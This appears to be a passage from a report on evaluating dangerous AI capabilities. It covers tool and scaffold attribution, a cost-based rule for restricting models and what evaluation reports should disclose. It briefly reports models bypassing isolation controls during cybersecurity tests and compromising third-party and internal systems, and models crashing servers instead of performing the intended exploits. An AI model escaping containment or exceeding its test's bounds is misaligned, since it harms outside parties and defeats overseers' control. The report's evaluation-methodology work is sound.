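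**Code execution** is harmless in the knowledge test as long as it replaces only arithmetic, like the molecular-weight and pH calculators in McCaslin and colleagues' example. But some scientific software comes with tables of reference data, and a container with internet access also lets the agent retrieve information. CAISI had this problem when it gave agents internet access so that they could install software. In the network attack, the agent acts by running code. A library of ready-made exploits carries out more of the attack itself, so a tester who provides one especially needs a score for the tools alone.

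The tester must also decide in advance what counts as a successful attack. CAISI found that models crashed servers with generic denial-of-service attacks instead of exploiting the flaws they were supposed to find. Crashing a server can cause serious harm, but it isn't evidence that an agent can steal records.

Scaffolds can supply knowledge without containing any documents. In McCaslin and colleagues' example, the testers break complex laboratory protocols into a sequence of questions. The model learns the steps and their order from the sequence, and working these out may be part of what the test is meant to measure. In the network attack, a scaffold that makes the model write its own plan doesn't cause this problem. But if the tester writes the plan after studying the network, a human has helped, even if nobody intervenes during the run.

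Any public scaffold may suit the attack test, but the tester should check that it works with the model. METR (2024) suggests checking that the model is not noticeably worse than earlier generations at basic skills such as following instructions and using tools in the right format. If it is, the setup is probably at fault.

**A helper model** that differs from the tested model brings knowledge from its own training, so success with its help can't show whether the data removal failed. A copy of the tested model adds computing power but no new knowledge. In the network attack evaluation, a different helper is acceptable if attackers could obtain it, but the claim must then be about the tested model and its helper together.

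The two tests also differ greatly in risk. The knowledge test can run in a closed container, where the main danger is that the questions leak. The attack test needs stronger containment than testers may expect. According to *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026), OpenAI reported that its models bypassed isolation controls during internal cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026 and compromised third parties' systems and parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. The evaluations lacked the safeguards that OpenAI applies to its products.

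### Weighing a false alarm against a miss

Even with evaluation results, a company can make two mistakes. It can restrict a harmless model (a false alarm) or release a dangerous one (a miss). Let *p* be the probability that the model is dangerous, meaning that restricting it would prevent serious harm. Let C_false and C_miss measure how bad a false alarm and a miss would be, respectively.

If the company restricts the model, its expected loss is (1 − *p*) × C_false. If it doesn't, its expected loss is *p* × C_miss. Restriction is the better choice when the second amount is larger, which happens when

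*p* > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/21, or about 5%. If it is five times as bad, the threshold is 1/6, or about 17%. Only the ratio matters, so nobody has to estimate the harm of a catastrophe in dollars. But the company is badly placed to choose the ratio alone, because outsiders would suffer most of the harm from a miss.

The threshold also depends on the restriction. Extra monitoring might be only 1/200 as bad as a miss, which would make it worthwhile whenever *p* exceeds about 0.5%. A company can therefore start monitoring a model on evidence too weak to justify withholding it.

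Testers in other fields face the same choice. The international network gives the example of software that screens job applicants, where one employer may care most about not missing strong candidates and another about filtering out weak ones.

To apply the rule to assistance, suppose 10 of every 100 new models are dangerous and a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm. The company restricts every model that succeeds on the test and releases every model that fails. A test with little help misses six of the ten dangerous models and raises no false alarms. A test with generous help misses one, but nine of the 90 harmless models also succeed because the tools do the task for them.

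| Policy | Misses | False alarms | Total cost, in false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release every model | 10 | 0 | 200 |
| Test with little help | 6 | 0 | 120 |
| Restrict every model | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| Test with generous help | 1 | 9 | 29 |

The test with little help produces no false positives, yet using it is worse than restricting every model without a test. Of the 96 models that fail it, six are dangerous, or about 6%. This is above the 5% threshold, so a failure doesn't justify release. With generous help, only one of the 82 models that fail is dangerous, or about 1%.

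Generous help stops being useful if the tools are so strong that almost any model succeeds with them. If 80 of the 90 harmless models succeeded, the total cost would be 100, and the company would again do better to restrict everything. Before adding a powerful tool, a tester should therefore check how a weak model does with it.

After the test with generous help, the company has restricted nine dangerous models and nine harmless ones. It could investigate further and release those whose success came from the tools rather than the model. Each harmless model it releases reduces its loss by one unit, but each dangerous model it releases by mistake adds 20. If it correctly released eight models and wrongly released one, it would be 12 units worse off than if it had kept all 18 restricted. This supports METR's practice of making it harder to dismiss a success than to repair a failure.

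None of this justifies crediting a model with its tools' work. The rule's low threshold already accounts for the fact that missing a dangerous capability is worse than raising a false alarm. If testers also inflate the score to be cautious, the company adjusts for this twice, and nobody can tell how large the total margin of caution is.

The score has to be accurate because other readers, such as governments and next year's testers, will use it for decisions in which mistakes have different consequences. In the example, if the model succeeded, honest testers would report that it completed the attack with the listed tools, that they do not yet know how much the tools contributed, and that the company is restricting the model in the meantime because there is about a 50% chance that it is dangerous.

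### What the report should disclose

Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI*, a guide for policymakers, suggests asking exactly what somebody is claiming, what they tested, and what evidence connects the two. Readers often can't tell what was tested. In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) describe two reports whose SWE-bench Verified scores for nominally the same model differed by about ten points. After spending an afternoon with both reports and the benchmark's code, they still didn't know which score to cite.

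They then scored twelve well-known benchmark papers on how fully they disclosed five things: the benchmark, the scaffold, the model's settings, the cost and the types of failure. The eight papers on agent benchmarks averaged 0.38 out of 1, and the four on older non-agent benchmarks averaged 0.66. None of the eight reported the cost of running the models, and none fully identified the container. One person did all the scoring in a single pass, and the papers introduce benchmarks rather than report on a model's safety, so the averages are only a rough guide to how much safety reports disclose.

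McCaslin and colleagues' standard is closer to what a dangerous-capability test needs. Its 28 criteria cover the threat, the test, the elicitation, the results, the human comparison and the interpretation. It measures only the quality of reporting, so a badly designed evaluation can still meet it. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced draft guidance that also covers reporting, but for automated benchmarks in general.

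The list below draws mainly on McCaslin and colleagues, Moghadasi and Ghaderi, and the international network. Because of the problem of misattribution, this report adds the entry on rejected assistance and the request for a score from the tools without the model.

| What to disclose | Why another team needs it |
|---|---|
| The claim, the actor, the decision, and the scores that would rule the capability in or out | To judge whether the assistance suited the purpose |
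| The exact model version, the date of the runs, active safeguards and the number of refusals | Providers can silently change the model behind a name, and a refusal isn't a lack of ability |
| The scaffold's version, prompts and stopping rule, and any changes it made to itself during a run | To reproduce the conditions |
| A fingerprint of the container's contents | A container's label can later point to different contents |
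| Every tool, document store and helper model, and the network access | To see what could have supplied a target skill |
| Assistance that the testers considered and rejected, with reasons | To spot an unrealistically ill-equipped attacker |
| Limits on tokens, time and attempts, the actual cost, and how attempts were combined | To distinguish one success in one attempt from one in a hundred |
| How often the model used each tool, and every human intervention | To distinguish access from use, and an unaided agent from a guided one |
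| Scores with less help, and from the tools without the model, or the reason for not running these tests | To separate the model's contribution |
| Settings tried and discarded during elicitation | To judge how hard the testers tried and whether they tuned to the test |
| Failures by type, the margin of error, and the testers' ties to the developer | To judge how far to trust the result |

The scaffold needs a full entry because its effect can exceed the difference between models of similar ability, as Zhang and colleagues found.

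Scores with different amounts of help are most informative if the testers change one thing at a time. McCaslin and colleagues' sample answer doesn't do this. Its fictional AI model scores 47.3% under standard conditions, 52.6% with additional scaffolding, and 63.7% when the testers also raise the resource limits and keep the best of five answers. A reader can't tell how much each of the last two changes contributed to the 11-point increase. If the testers could rule out the capability only when the score was below 60%, their conclusion would depend on that increase.

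Full disclosure can also help attackers. A scaffold that greatly improves a model's hacking is itself an attack tool, and a set of questions about dangerous viruses can serve as a study guide. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry department (ISED), recommends transparency by default, with different levels of detail for the public, trusted bodies such as government institutes, and the developer. McCaslin and colleagues let developers leave out sensitive details if an independent party sees them and confirms in the report that it has seen them.

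For a dangerous toolchain, the public version of the report could list the kinds of tools, the limits, and the scores with and without each tool, while a government institute receives the code. Outsiders could then see how much the result depended on the assistance, though they would have to rely on the institute to confirm that the scaffold worked as described.
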